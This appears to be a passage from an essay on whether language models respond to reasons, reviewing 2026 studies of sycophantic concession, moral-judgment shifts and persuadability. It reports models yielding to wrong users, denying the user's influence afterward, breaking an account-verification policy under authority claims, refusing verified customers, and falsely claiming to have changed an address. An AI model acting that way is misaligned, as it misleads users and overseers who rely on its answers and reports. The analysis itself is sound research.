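Psychologists met the same problem when they asked people to report faint signals, since someone who says "yes" every time will never miss one. They dealt with it using signal detection theory, which assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence and that the observer responds when the amount passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models that must decide whether to act. When a model is criticised, the evidence is whatever inclines it towards the critic's answer. If the model can tell right critics from wrong ones at all, right critics produce more evidence on average, though the two distributions overlap.

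Let H be the share of right critics to whom the model concedes, which is its correction rate, and F the share of wrong critics to whom it concedes. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.2) is −0.84 and z(0.95) is 1.64. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in units of their spread. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the model tends to concede, and a positive c means it tends not to.

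Here are two invented models:

| Model | Concedes to right critics | Concedes to wrong critics | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 |
| Pliant | 95% | 80% | 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 | −½ × (1.64 + 0.84) = −1.24 |

The pliant model is worse at telling right critics from wrong ones, although it would look better if we measured only how many of its errors it corrects. If we pick one right critic and one wrong critic at random, the right one will produce more evidence about 88% of the time in the balanced model and 71% of the time in the pliant one. With a lower threshold, the balanced model could also correct 95% of its errors, and it would then concede to about 48% of wrong critics, compared with 80% for the pliant model.

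A model that always concedes, never concedes, or decides by coin toss has equal H and F, so its d' is zero.

How readily a model should concede depends on how often its critics are right, so a low threshold is sometimes justified. In the earlier example, users objected to 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. After these objections, the balanced model would have 16 right answers and the pliant model 13. But if more than 80% of objections were correct, the pliant model would have more right answers, even though it is worse at telling sound objections from unsound ones.

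Real models can also differ in bias without differing much in sensitivity. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark on when to use a software tool, where gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) when cases that need the tool count as much as cases that don't. Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't. Dong and colleagues also shifted the internal activations in copies of four models, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. This moved the models' thresholds without significantly changing their sensitivity.

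### The same challenge from right and wrong users

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in seven models from four companies. They asked each model about 1,860 questions, four times each, in law, health, business, computer science, natural science and mathematics. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way all four times, up to 150 that it got right and 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then urged a wrong answer where the model had been right, and the correct answer where it had been wrong. The user's wording was the same in both cases except for the answer and the title of any book cited.

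The user applied four types of pressure. In *plain disagreement*, the user wrote something like "That's wrong" and asked for the other answer. In some of these conversations, the user first claimed to be a student, a manager or a government regulator. In *authority*, the user claimed expertise, and in *citation*, the user named a textbook without reporting what it said. These three types grew stronger over three turns. In *persistence*, the user repeated "No, the answer is [answer]" up to five times. In a neutral control, the user only asked the model to double-check, up to three times. The whole study of answers included about 23,000 conversations.

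None of the messages contained an argument, so the model had sufficient reason to revise only if the user's answer was correct, and it could find this out only by working through the question again. The experiment therefore tests whether a challenge leads a model to see that a proposed answer is better than its own, but not whether the model can distinguish a sound argument from a bad one.

The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model conceded to a wrong user, followed by the percentage in which it conceded to a right one.

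| Model | Plain disagreement | Authority | Citation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3 / 40 | 5 / 56 | 14 / 70 | 21 / 83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 / 46 | 7 / 61 | 14 / 67 | 25 / 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 / 79 | 82 / 92 | 97 / 93 | 93 / 96 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53 / 83 | 75 / 90 | 78 / 86 | 69 / 92 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56 / 84 | 66 / 88 | 81 / 91 | 69 / 91 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74 / 90 | 62 / 88 | 74 / 86 | 79 / 89 |
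| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 / 99 | 97 / 99 | 96 / 98 | 100 / 99 |

Llama has the highest correction rate of the seven models, but it is also very nearly the universal conceder, since it gave way to almost every user who was wrong. Basta and colleagues don't interpret its d' because, when rates are close to 100%, one or two conversations change z a great deal. Under the neutral control, Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers, so instability alone doesn't explain its concessions. The two GPT-6 models had d' values between 1.5 and 1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9 under every type of pressure.

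GPT-6 Luna's results show that pressure can make a model readier to concede without changing how well it tells who is right. Luna corrected 46% of its errors and abandoned 4% of its right answers under plain disagreement, compared with 83% and 25% under persistence. Its d' hardly differed (1.64 and 1.61), but its bias, c, fell from 0.92 to −0.13. Part of the drop in c may be because the persistent user had up to five attempts and the disagreeing user only three.

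Under the neutral control, a request to double-check, models changed between 0% and 21% of their correct answers and between 3% and 40% of their incorrect ones. Every model conceded more often under every type of pressure, so Basta and colleagues conclude that reconsideration alone can't explain the concessions. But the request to double-check doesn't include another answer. A specific alternative could help a model find its mistake, and the comparison can't separate that help from the effect of being contradicted.

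A more serious problem is that users who were right and users who were wrong challenged the model on different questions. A model's errors probably fall on the harder questions, where it may change its answer more readily whatever the user proposes. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* made a similar suggestion about low confidence. A model could therefore get a d' above zero by conceding whenever its confidence was low, without examining the user's answer. Keeping only questions that the model answered consistently reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that d' is not direct evidence that a model recognises a valid correction. A better test would use only questions the model got wrong, with the user urging the correct answer in some conversations and a different wrong answer in others.

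The figures also depend on the assumption that evidence varies equally for right and wrong critics, which Basta and colleagues did not test. The figures cover only questions on which a model gave the same answer every time, so they may not extend to questions on which its answers vary.

### Citations and forceful wording

Basta and colleagues take their standard from research on *epistemic vigilance*, the ability to assess both a message's source and its content. By this standard, a citation that a model can't check should have no more effect than plain disagreement. In five of the seven models, citations had more effect, lowering c by between 0.23 (GPT-6 Luna) and 0.93 (DeepSeek) compared with plain disagreement from a user who stated no identity. Ministral 3B showed no such effect, and Llama conceded almost every time even without citations.

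A lower threshold might be reasonable on its own, since someone who can name a textbook may be more likely to be right. But in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models, citations also reduced sensitivity. DeepSeek conceded to 97% of users who cited a textbook for a wrong answer and to 93% of those who cited one for the right answer. Its d' was −0.45, but the 95% interval includes zero (−1.08 to 0.05), so it may have been unable to tell the two groups apart rather than more likely to concede to users who were wrong.

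This result is more striking because right users cited real, standard textbooks, such as *Gray's Anatomy for Students*, while wrong users cited books that Basta and colleagues had invented. A model familiar with the real books had an extra clue about who was right, which should have raised its sensitivity. The same clue makes the GPT-6 results harder to interpret. Sensitivity fell only slightly, but recognising the real titles may have hidden a larger loss.

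Stronger wording had little effect. Four people rated the pressure in each message, and the ratings ranged from 2.25 for "I disagree with that" to 6.5 for a claim to be one of the recognised authorities on the subject. For a quarter of the questions, Basta and colleagues tested every level of strength, each in a separate conversation with a single challenge. Only Ministral 14B conceded more often as the rating rose, with each extra point multiplying the odds of a concession by about 1.3 (slope 0.26). In that model the effect was largest for citations. For GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, each extra point cut the odds roughly in half (slopes −0.66 and −0.64). That could be a sensible response to bluster, but these estimates rest on fairly few conversations, and the data for some message types were too lopsided to give a usable slope.

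When pressure increased over the conversation, the first challenge was the most effective in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and whether the user was right. This doesn't show that the later, stronger messages were less effective in themselves, because the conversations in which the model was easiest to sway had already ended by the second turn.

### What the models said had moved them

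After each conversation, Basta and colleagues asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer, and why. The model had revised only after hearing from the user, so a reply that denied the message's influence left out the obvious trigger. After concessions to an unsupported assertion, a claim of authority or repetition, five of the seven models denied the user's influence in less than 10% of cases. The denial rate after concessions to users who were wrong was 16.4% for Ministral 14B and 30.5% for Ministral 8B, and it was about a third for both models when the user was right.

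These figures are less reliable than the concession rates. Three people who classified a sample of the explanations agreed only moderately with one another. At least 11.8% of the explanations addressed the wrong message. Basta and colleagues had asked the model to restate its final answer just before asking for the explanation, and it took "my previous message" to mean that request. Llama made this mistake in 44% of the explanations it gave after conceding to a user who was wrong.

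Even if the model credited the user, that would not show that it had recognised a reason. The statement "Your message made me reconsider" would be true whether the model reworked the problem or gave in.

### A policy with a visible reason

In a second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents. A customer asked to change the email address on an account, which company policy allowed only if a system message reported that the customer's verification was valid. The customer then pressed the request by claiming authority, citing a source, saying that others agreed, or simply repeating the request. The study covered thirty scenarios and 10,080 conversations.

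DeepSeek, Llama, Ministral 14B and both GPT-6 models never changed the address without valid verification, in 960 such conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. Llama could hardly distinguish right users from wrong ones on exam questions, but it discriminated almost perfectly here. This is probably because a line in the conversation reported whether the verification was valid, and the instructions spelled out what followed from it, whereas on the exam questions Llama had to work out for itself who was right. So the fact that it gave in to every critic in the first study doesn't show that it is generally unable to recognise reasons. But all thirty scenarios here came from one template, and the instructions told the model that it could not override the verification result, so a model could pass by following a simple rule.

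The two smaller Ministral models did worse. In scenarios that it had handled correctly without pressure, Ministral 3B changed the address without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations. In 45 of these, the customer had claimed authority. This was 36% of the conversations with such a claim, compared with at most 5% under any other type of pressure. Ministral 8B broke the policy in only 12 of 960 conversations, but it also refused half of the verified customers. In another 20% of the verified cases, it falsely told the customer that it had changed the address.

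### An instruction to revise only on evidence

Basta and colleagues also tried to improve discrimination by instructing the model to treat insistence, claimed expertise and appeals to what others think as reasons to check its answer again, and to change the answer only if a specific argument or fact held up. They told it to ask for a reason if the user gave none, and to accept facts about the user's situation that only the user could know, which would cover what the brother said about the loan.

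They tested the instruction on three models, using the questions from the first study. When users claimed authority, Llama's concessions fell from 97% to 11% for users who were wrong, but also from 99% to 38% for users who were right. GPT-6 Luna's concessions fell from 7% to 1% for wrong users and from 61% to 32% for right ones. Ministral 3B's concessions to wrong users rose from 62% to 78%, and its correction rate barely changed. Only Llama improved overall at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, and some of that gain came from no longer conceding almost every time. Compared with a bare warning not to simply agree with the user, the instruction clearly helped Llama only when users gave citations. In Luna, it mainly raised the threshold for conceding.

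The instruction was to weigh arguments, but the simulated users never offered any, so this was not a fair test of its main idea. The users also didn't answer questions, although the models asked a clarifying question in 16.9% of the first study's conversations. A real user might have explained her reasoning when asked, and the model could then have revised for a reason.

### Moral reasons

Fischer and Ravizza also require that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral. A model that could recognise its mistakes in algebra and pharmacology but could not recognise any moral reason would fail this requirement, however high its d'. Basta and colleagues' questions don't test this ability, but an experimenter can add a moral consideration to a case and check whether the model's judgment changes.

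Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 22 models. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive", then used GPT-4o to write up to three variants of each and reviewed the variants by hand. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The *consequentialist* variant adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The *emotional* variant adds a recording of the hostages' screams and pleas, and in the *relational* variant the hostages are "your family". There were 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variants. Each model answered every version 60 times, with different question wordings and with the two actions in both orders.

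In 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule in the original dilemmas was below one half. The variants moved nearly all models towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and strict models moved about as much as lenient ones. On average, the consequentialist variants had the largest effect and the relational ones the smallest. The order was reversed among 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas. The share who chose to break the rule rose by 8.3 percentage points in the consequentialist variants, 10.5 in the emotional ones and 12.2 in the relational ones. They had been told to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family over consequences.

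Agreeing with people's verdicts is also different from responding to the same considerations. GPT-4o-mini matched the human preference on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%. Yet the emotional variants that shifted people's judgments most also tended to shift OpenHermes's most, with a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. With only 20 dilemmas, the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance, but OpenHermes still responded to the variants in a similar way to people despite its low rate of agreement with them.

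It is less clear that the shifts were responses to moral reasons. The prevention of further crimes is a new consideration in favour of the killing. But it was already fairly obvious from the original that the killing could prevent innocent deaths, so a model that had weighed this properly the first time should hardly shift. Moral philosophers dispute whether it is more permissible to kill for one's own family than for strangers. Sauter and Schirmer could strengthen or suppress the shifts in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, by altering its internal activations. This suggests that the model carries some internal trace of the added context, but not that it treats the context as a reason.

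The study also has a gap like the one that let the universal conceder pass. All three kinds of variant are designed to make breaking the rule more attractive, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control with morally irrelevant changes. A model that became more permissive whenever a story contained extra detail would therefore look sensitive to moral context. Two findings count against this explanation. The relational variants still produced a shift, though they were only about a word and a half longer than the originals on average. The consequentialist variants moved models by an average of 13.9 points for the rule against disabling anyone, but only 0.4 points for the rule against cheating. A direct test would need variants with morally irrelevant details, such as the colour of the gang leader's car.

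## Following the strength of reasons (regularity)

A model can recognise some sound criticisms and still weigh criticisms in a way that makes no sense. Fischer and Ravizza require regularity to rule this out. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes passages from their book in which a regularly receptive agent sees how reasons fit together and why one is stronger than another. The agent also understands that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger one must be too. A buyer who would balk at a $5 million concert ticket but not at a $6 million one lacks this understanding.

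### The imaginary interview

Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interview to decide whether an agent's pattern is good enough. A third party asks the agent about the actual situation and a range of hypothetical ones, then judges whether the answers form an understandable pattern, given the agent's own preferences, values and beliefs. A man who cares a great deal about deadlines may treat a missed deadline as a stronger reason than a small financial loss, and the interviewer can understand this without agreeing with him. Todd and Tognazzini add that the agent must be disposed to explain the pattern but need not do so.

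The pattern only needs to be minimal. Fischer and Ravizza say that regularity need not be absolute, because everyone makes some mistakes, and that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgement.

They also require the pattern to be "minimally grounded in reality". Suppose a man won't repay his debts because he believes banknotes carry a curse. He is more reluctant to hand over a large sum than a small one, and most reluctant when he is fond of the lender. An interviewer who knows about this belief could predict every answer he gives. But his answers are not based on the real reasons for and against repaying.

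The interviewer can ask a language model what it would advise if the facts were different, or can change the facts and replay the conversation. Replays are better evidence, since a model may be wrong about what it would do. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes something close to a real panel of interviewers. Human annotators looked at how models' beliefs shifted over several rounds of persuasion and consistently found the shifts reasonable in direction and size. But they rated the shifts round by round, whereas regularity concerns how an agent's responses to different reasons compare.

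### A ladder of reasons

Suppose a man owes a friend $600 and has promised to repay her on Friday. He asks a model whether he can put it off for a month so that he can afford a trip, and the model replies that a month won't do any harm. He then objects. An experimenter replays the conversation 100 times with each of five objections. They all begin with "That's wrong" and keep the same calm tone, but four of them add a fact about what the delay will mean for the friend. Here are invented results for three models, as the number of replays in which the model withdraws its advice:

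| What the man adds to "That's wrong" | Rising model | Flat model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 92 | 41 |
| She would rather have the money now | 15 | 94 | 78 |
| She will have to pay a $40 late fee on her rent | 52 | 93 | 22 |
| Her electricity will go off | 88 | 95 | 83 |
| She will be evicted | 97 | 94 | 35 |

Hardly anyone would dispute the order of these reasons, whatever they think about debts between friends, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance at which point the man ought to pay on time.

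The rising model behaves as a regularly receptive adviser would. The rates don't have to climb gradually. A model that never revised for the first three objections and always revised for the last two would also meet the condition, since it would have a fixed threshold for how much harm warrants revision.

The flat model is harder to fault than it looks. If a weaker reason is sufficient, a stronger one must be, so the revision rates r should never fall as the reasons get stronger:

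r1 ≤ r2 ≤ r3 ≤ r4 ≤ r5

A flat line satisfies this, apart from a point or two of sampling noise. But it gives no sign that the model understands why one reason is stronger than another, so a test of regularity also has to measure the total rise, r5 − r1, which is 91 points for the rising model and 2 for the flat one.

A high flat line can have an innocent explanation, though. The model may have been undecided about its first answer, and might have given the opposite advice if the man had merely asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, account for this by comparing each conversation that contains a critical message with a control in which that message is deleted. Over about 760,000 replays with eleven models, they found that the effect of criticism was several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided. The models' ranking under messages that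 asserted the opposite verdict was also almost unrelated to their ranking under messages that merely challenged the model. The experimenter should therefore not use "Are you sure?" for one objection and "That's wrong" for the next.

The erratic model has the same defect as the ticket buyer. It revises its advice in 78 of 100 replays when the friend would like her money but in only 22 of 100 when she will have to pay a late fee, a drop far too large to be chance. If the model gave weight to people's wishes but not to small sums, that would explain the drop, but not why it mostly stands by its advice when she is about to lose her home. Its average concession rate over the five objections is 52%, the same as the rising model's, so an experiment that reported only averages could not distinguish the two models.

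The objection without a reason should perhaps contain an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the friend's front door, so that all five objections give the model something new to read. Irrelevant material can affect moral choices. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that negative distractors made models less likely to choose helpful behaviour than neutral ones did, and positive distractors made them more likely.

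Experiments on evidence give a mixed picture of how well models follow the strength of reasons. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) presented models with findings for and against hypotheses, such as that a drug increases a gene's activity. On average, every model's belief rose after supporting findings and fell after refuting ones, and most models gave little weight to inconclusive findings. This is the right order, but averages over whole categories can hide odd responses to particular findings.

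However, repetition can matter more than it should. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models sets of documents that contradicted their answers. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6% of cases when the documents contained distinct evidence and in 76.5% when they were paraphrases of a single document. Distinct evidence worked better when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases overtook it as more were added. Sauter and Schirmer found something similar with moral dilemmas. When a variant added redundant information, such as emotional detail in a crisis that was already life-or-death, the models' judgments often shifted while people's barely moved.

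Models also differ in which kind of message works best on them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that bare doubt worked better than an emotional appeal on one small model and worse on another.

### A model with one blind spot

Tony can recognise everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them, so he would do well on most ladders. Todd and Tognazzini use him to pose a dilemma for Fischer and Ravizza. If his pattern of recognition counts as understandable, he is responsible even for slapping you. If it doesn't, he is not responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise. Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs.

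One option is to say that receptivity is "all of a piece", as Fischer and Ravizza say of reactivity. Anyone who can recognise one sufficient reason could then recognise them all, so Tony would be impossible. But many critics reject this claim about reactivity, and it is less plausible about receptivity, since people seem to be unable to recognise particular kinds of reasons.

A weaker repair restricts the claim to reasons of the same type. If your friend admits that he should have kept his promise to Jim but says he cannot see why he should have kept his promise to Jill, you would suspect him of being obstinate or lying about Jim. Todd and Tognazzini find this repair appealing, but the same problem arises between types of reason. A second Tony could be blind to everybody's pain while recognising every other type of reason. Whenever pain was the only reason not to do something, he would be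 in the first Tony's position.

They prefer to add a separate requirement that the agent be receptive to the *actual* reason. In some possible scenario where the same mechanism operates and the same sufficient reason is present, the agent must recognise that reason. Tony meets this requirement when he slaps Jessica but not when he slaps you, so he is responsible only for slapping Jessica.

A model might respond to harm, need, what people want and what they can afford, but never to the fact that somebody gave their word. On the ladder above, it would look like the rising model, because all the added facts concern harm to the friend. On a second ladder, running from "I said I'd try to pay this month" to "I swore to her in writing that I would", its revision rates would stay low. If an experimenter tested ten types of reason, and the model revised in 90% of cases for nine of them and 3% for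 promises, the overall rate would still be about 81%. If the experimenter put all ten types on one ladder, the promise would cause a sudden dip, and the model might seem erratic. Only separate ladders for each type of reason would show that the model consistently fails to respond to promises.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test for one kind of blind spot. If two prompts have the same morally relevant structure and differ only in details that shouldn't matter, a morally sensitive model should identify much the same features in both. The first Tony would fail, because swapping Jessica for you changes nothing of moral importance. But a model that always overlooks promises would pass, because it would miss the promise in both versions.

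Todd and Tognazzini's preferred repair needs adjusting before it can apply to models. They require only one scenario in which the agent recognises the actual reason. For a program that samples its replies, that might be one replay in a thousand, and a user whose good reason has a one in a thousand chance of being recognised is not much better off than you are with Tony. It would be more informative to measure how often the model recognises the reason across replays. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, leave room for this kind of grading when they suggest that the details of what an agent is receptive and reactive to could help determine how much blame the agent deserves. Grading would suit a model that notices promises only when they are solemn, but it would not help with Tony, who could not have recognised your pain at all.

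### Nearness, ownership and numbers

Blind spots are gaps in an otherwise sensible pattern. A model could also follow a pattern that is easy to understand but has little to do with reasons. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found several possible examples when they tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. Each model placed its judgment on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). Wang and Koch read the probability of each number directly for seven of the models and estimated it from 20 replies for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

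The first experiment gave each model its earlier answer and an argument for a view one to six steps away, on the other side of the scale. In seven models, the argued-for view gained 3 to 9 percentage points less probability with each extra step. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, which shifted most toward views four steps away. When the view was four or more steps away, all the models lowered the probability of their earlier answer but moved very little of it to the exact view the argument supported.

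Differences in argument quality probably don't explain the effect of a view's distance from the model's own. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit to the view they defended, without telling it the distances. Controlling for these ratings, and for each argument's length and emotional tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. This doesn't show that the models ignored quality, because Wang and Koch didn't set out to vary it. Testing that would require weak and strong arguments for the same view.

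Wang and Koch's measure of resistance also exaggerates it. A model that always moved one step towards the critic would land exactly on a view one step away but never on a view five steps away. Wang and Koch therefore also calculated how much of the gap between the two views each model closed, but this has a similar problem, since one step is half of a two-step gap and a fifth of a five-step gap. GPT-5.4-mini closed 43% of the gap for views within two steps and 24% for views at least four steps away, or roughly 0.8 and 1.2 steps, so it moved further for the distant views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 46% and 12%, or roughly 0.8 and 0.6 steps, which suggests some real resistance.

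Some discounting of distant views would be reasonable in any case. If you have thought carefully about a dilemma and settled on 6, the right answer is more likely to be 4 than 1, so an argument for 1 should have to be stronger to change your mind, though a strong enough one still should.

Wang and Koch also ran the distance test on factual questions. Three of the four models showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not shift at all. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment. The evidence for this is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because they used only 17 factual items. They also kept only items that all four models answered correctly with at least 70% confidence. A model that doesn't shift in response to any argument can't shift less for distant views than for near ones. Moral questions that a model found equally obvious might also have shown no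 effect of distance.

In the second experiment, a line in the prompt attributed a view to somebody without giving an argument for it, for instance "Note that your previous answer was X", where X was an answer the model had not favoured. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model then rated that view as more likely than its original favourite.

| Model | Its own earlier answer | The user's | Another AI's |
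|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Phi-4 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

Much of this depended on the word "your". On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted view 81% of the time with "your" in the sentence and 13% without it. Once a model had adopted the planted view, an argument for its real original answer often failed to return it to that answer. Seven of the models kept between 26% and 47% of the adopted views, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%.

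In the third experiment, Wang and Koch gave each model three peers, which were copies of itself told to argue for particular positions. The two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence in their own answer roughly in proportion to the number of peers against them. Of the five stronger models, three held firm until all three peers opposed them, and two held firm even then. Wang and Koch interpret the difference as greater independence from the group. But each additional opponent also brought an additional argument, so the weaker models' steady loss of confidence could be a response to the arguments as well as to the number of opponents.

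Three of the stronger models did something harder to defend. GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer rose by 0.27 when one peer supported it and two opposed it, but by only 0.13 when all three supported it. On the face of it, replacing two supporting arguments with two opposing ones made the model more confident that it was right, which is the same pattern as refusing to pay five million but agreeing to pay six.

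A social psychologist would nevertheless recognise this behaviour. People also resist a majority more easily when they have one ally, defend positions they think they have taken, and concede more to views close to their own. An interviewer who knew this could predict the models' answers well. These patterns are "understandable" if that means only that someone who knows what the agent is like could explain them.

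That reading is too generous, because it would also admit the man with the cursed banknotes and the shop assistant who agrees with every customer. Treating a reason as stronger because it came from you is usually a mistake about its strength. Wang and Koch similarly call the patterns "inherited rather than rational", but they go a little too far in saying that nearness, ownership and headcount are not evidence at all. Disagreement from several independent people is evidence that you are wrong, and your own earlier verdict is evidence if you reached it carefully and have forgotten how. But the planted answers were not really the models' own, and the peers were not independent, so the patterns here tracked at best the appearance of evidence.

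Fischer and Ravizza can hardly demand freedom from group influence. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), people who were told what others thought often cited conformity as a reason for changing their judgment, while almost nobody in the control condition did. We don't usually conclude that such people are not responsible for what they do. Being swayed by a group is compatible with regularity as long as better reasons still make a difference.

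An experimenter could check this by running the loan ladder twice, once with the objections coming from the user and once with the same objections presented as the model's own earlier thoughts. Suppose the rising model's rates went from 6, 15, 52, 88 and 97 in the first run to 30, 44, 75, 94 and 99 in the second. The model would be giving objections too much weight when they were presented as its own, but its rates would still follow the strength of the reasons. If every rate went to 95 or above, the effect of presenting the objections as the model's own would have overwhelmed the effect of their strength.

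### Arguments for wrong answers

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) come closer to varying the arguments themselves. They had seven models write arguments of one, three, five or ten sentences for wrong answers to exam questions in 57 subjects. In a fresh session, a model answered the question and, if it was right, read one of these arguments and answered again. The only framing in the prompt was that "this reasoning supports another choice", with no annoyed user and no claim to expertise. They switched off written reasoning for all the models.

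Concession rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Argument length made little difference on average: the concession rate was 48.4% for one-sentence arguments and 50.2% for ten-sentence arguments. Two small Qwen models conceded about 10 points more often to the longest arguments than to the shortest, while the three firmest models conceded slightly less often, though their decline could be due to chance. Length is also a poor measure of strength, because a longer argument for a false conclusion may contain more plausible considerations but also gives the reader more chances to spot the mistake.

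Attribution had a clearer effect. All seven models conceded more often to the same argument when the researchers added a note that the model had produced it itself in an earlier session. The increase averaged 7.1 points and was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The note was true in this experiment, but the model had written the argument only because the researchers had told it to defend a wrong answer.

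They also had models read each other's ten-sentence arguments. The model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in concession rates, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12.0%. Arguments by Llama-3.1-8B succeeded against other models 24% of the time, and those by the three firmest models succeeded at least 57% of the time. Part of that gap arises because Llama's arguments were never tested on Llama itself, which conceded most readily. Still, which model wrote the argument seems to matter, so some of these models were responding to something in the arguments besides being contradicted.

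For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues then selected the argument that had changed the most models' answers. The average concession rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest increase, from 45.8% to 69.4%, while GPT-5.1's increase of 2.4 points could have been due to chance. They take this to show that models are sensitive to the quality of arguments. But they chose the arguments for their success against these same seven models, so some increase was bound to appear, whatever had made the arguments successful. Independent ratings would be needed to show that the successful arguments were better.

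Wrong arguments are also of limited use for testing regularity. An ideal reasoner would probably concede to very few of them, so its line would be flat and near zero. A model that conceded more often to cleverer sophistry would have a rising line but be worse. A rising line counts in a model's favour only when the arguments differ in how much they actually support their conclusions. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which the model is wrong and the argument supports the right answer.

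Averaged over the models, lengths and attributions, the concession rate varied widely by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, the highest of all 57 subjects. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest this is because a model can check a mathematical answer step by step, while plausible counterarguments are easier to construct on questions of interpretation. If so, models concede most often on subjects where they have the most trouble telling a strong argument from a merely fluent one.

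### Two advocates and a judge

Law has many questions on which both sides have real reasons. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed with each other. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Twenty judge set-ups, made up of various models with more or less written reasoning, then decided cases after reading one argument from each side. Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge who ignored the arguments would let every advocate win about half the time. For two advocates who won m1 and m2 of n contests, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as:

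p = |m1 − m2| / 2n

An advocate who wins 75% of the contests therefore gives a persuadability of 0.25. The average over all pairs of advocates was between 0.08 and 0.20, which means the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

A low figure can mean that a judge holds to its own view of the case, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and decides more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the judge decided the case without any arguments and then saw a single argument for the opposite result, either as part of a fresh question or as a user's reply to its decision. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each change altered the outcome for six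 of the judges.

| Judge | Order swapped | One-sided argument, fresh question | One-sided argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (more reasoning) | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (with reasoning) | 22 | 44 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 | 74 | 46 |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 58 | 82 | 77 |

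GPT-5-nano had one of the lowest persuadability figures with two advocates, but apparently not because it formed firm views. Its verdict depended on the order of the arguments in more than half of the trials, and it usually gave in when it saw only one side, which fits the profile of an erratic model. Gemini's low figure looks more like judgment, since Gemini seldom changed its verdict in any of the tests.

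The Claude models are the most relevant to revision under criticism. Sonnet changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it read the opposing argument as part of a fresh question, and in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to what it had just decided. The facts were the same in both cases, and if anything, seeing its own reasoning should have made Sonnet less likely to change its verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. A model judging between two advocates has no single user's position to agree with, so its performance in that setting may be a poor guide to how it handles a user who objects.

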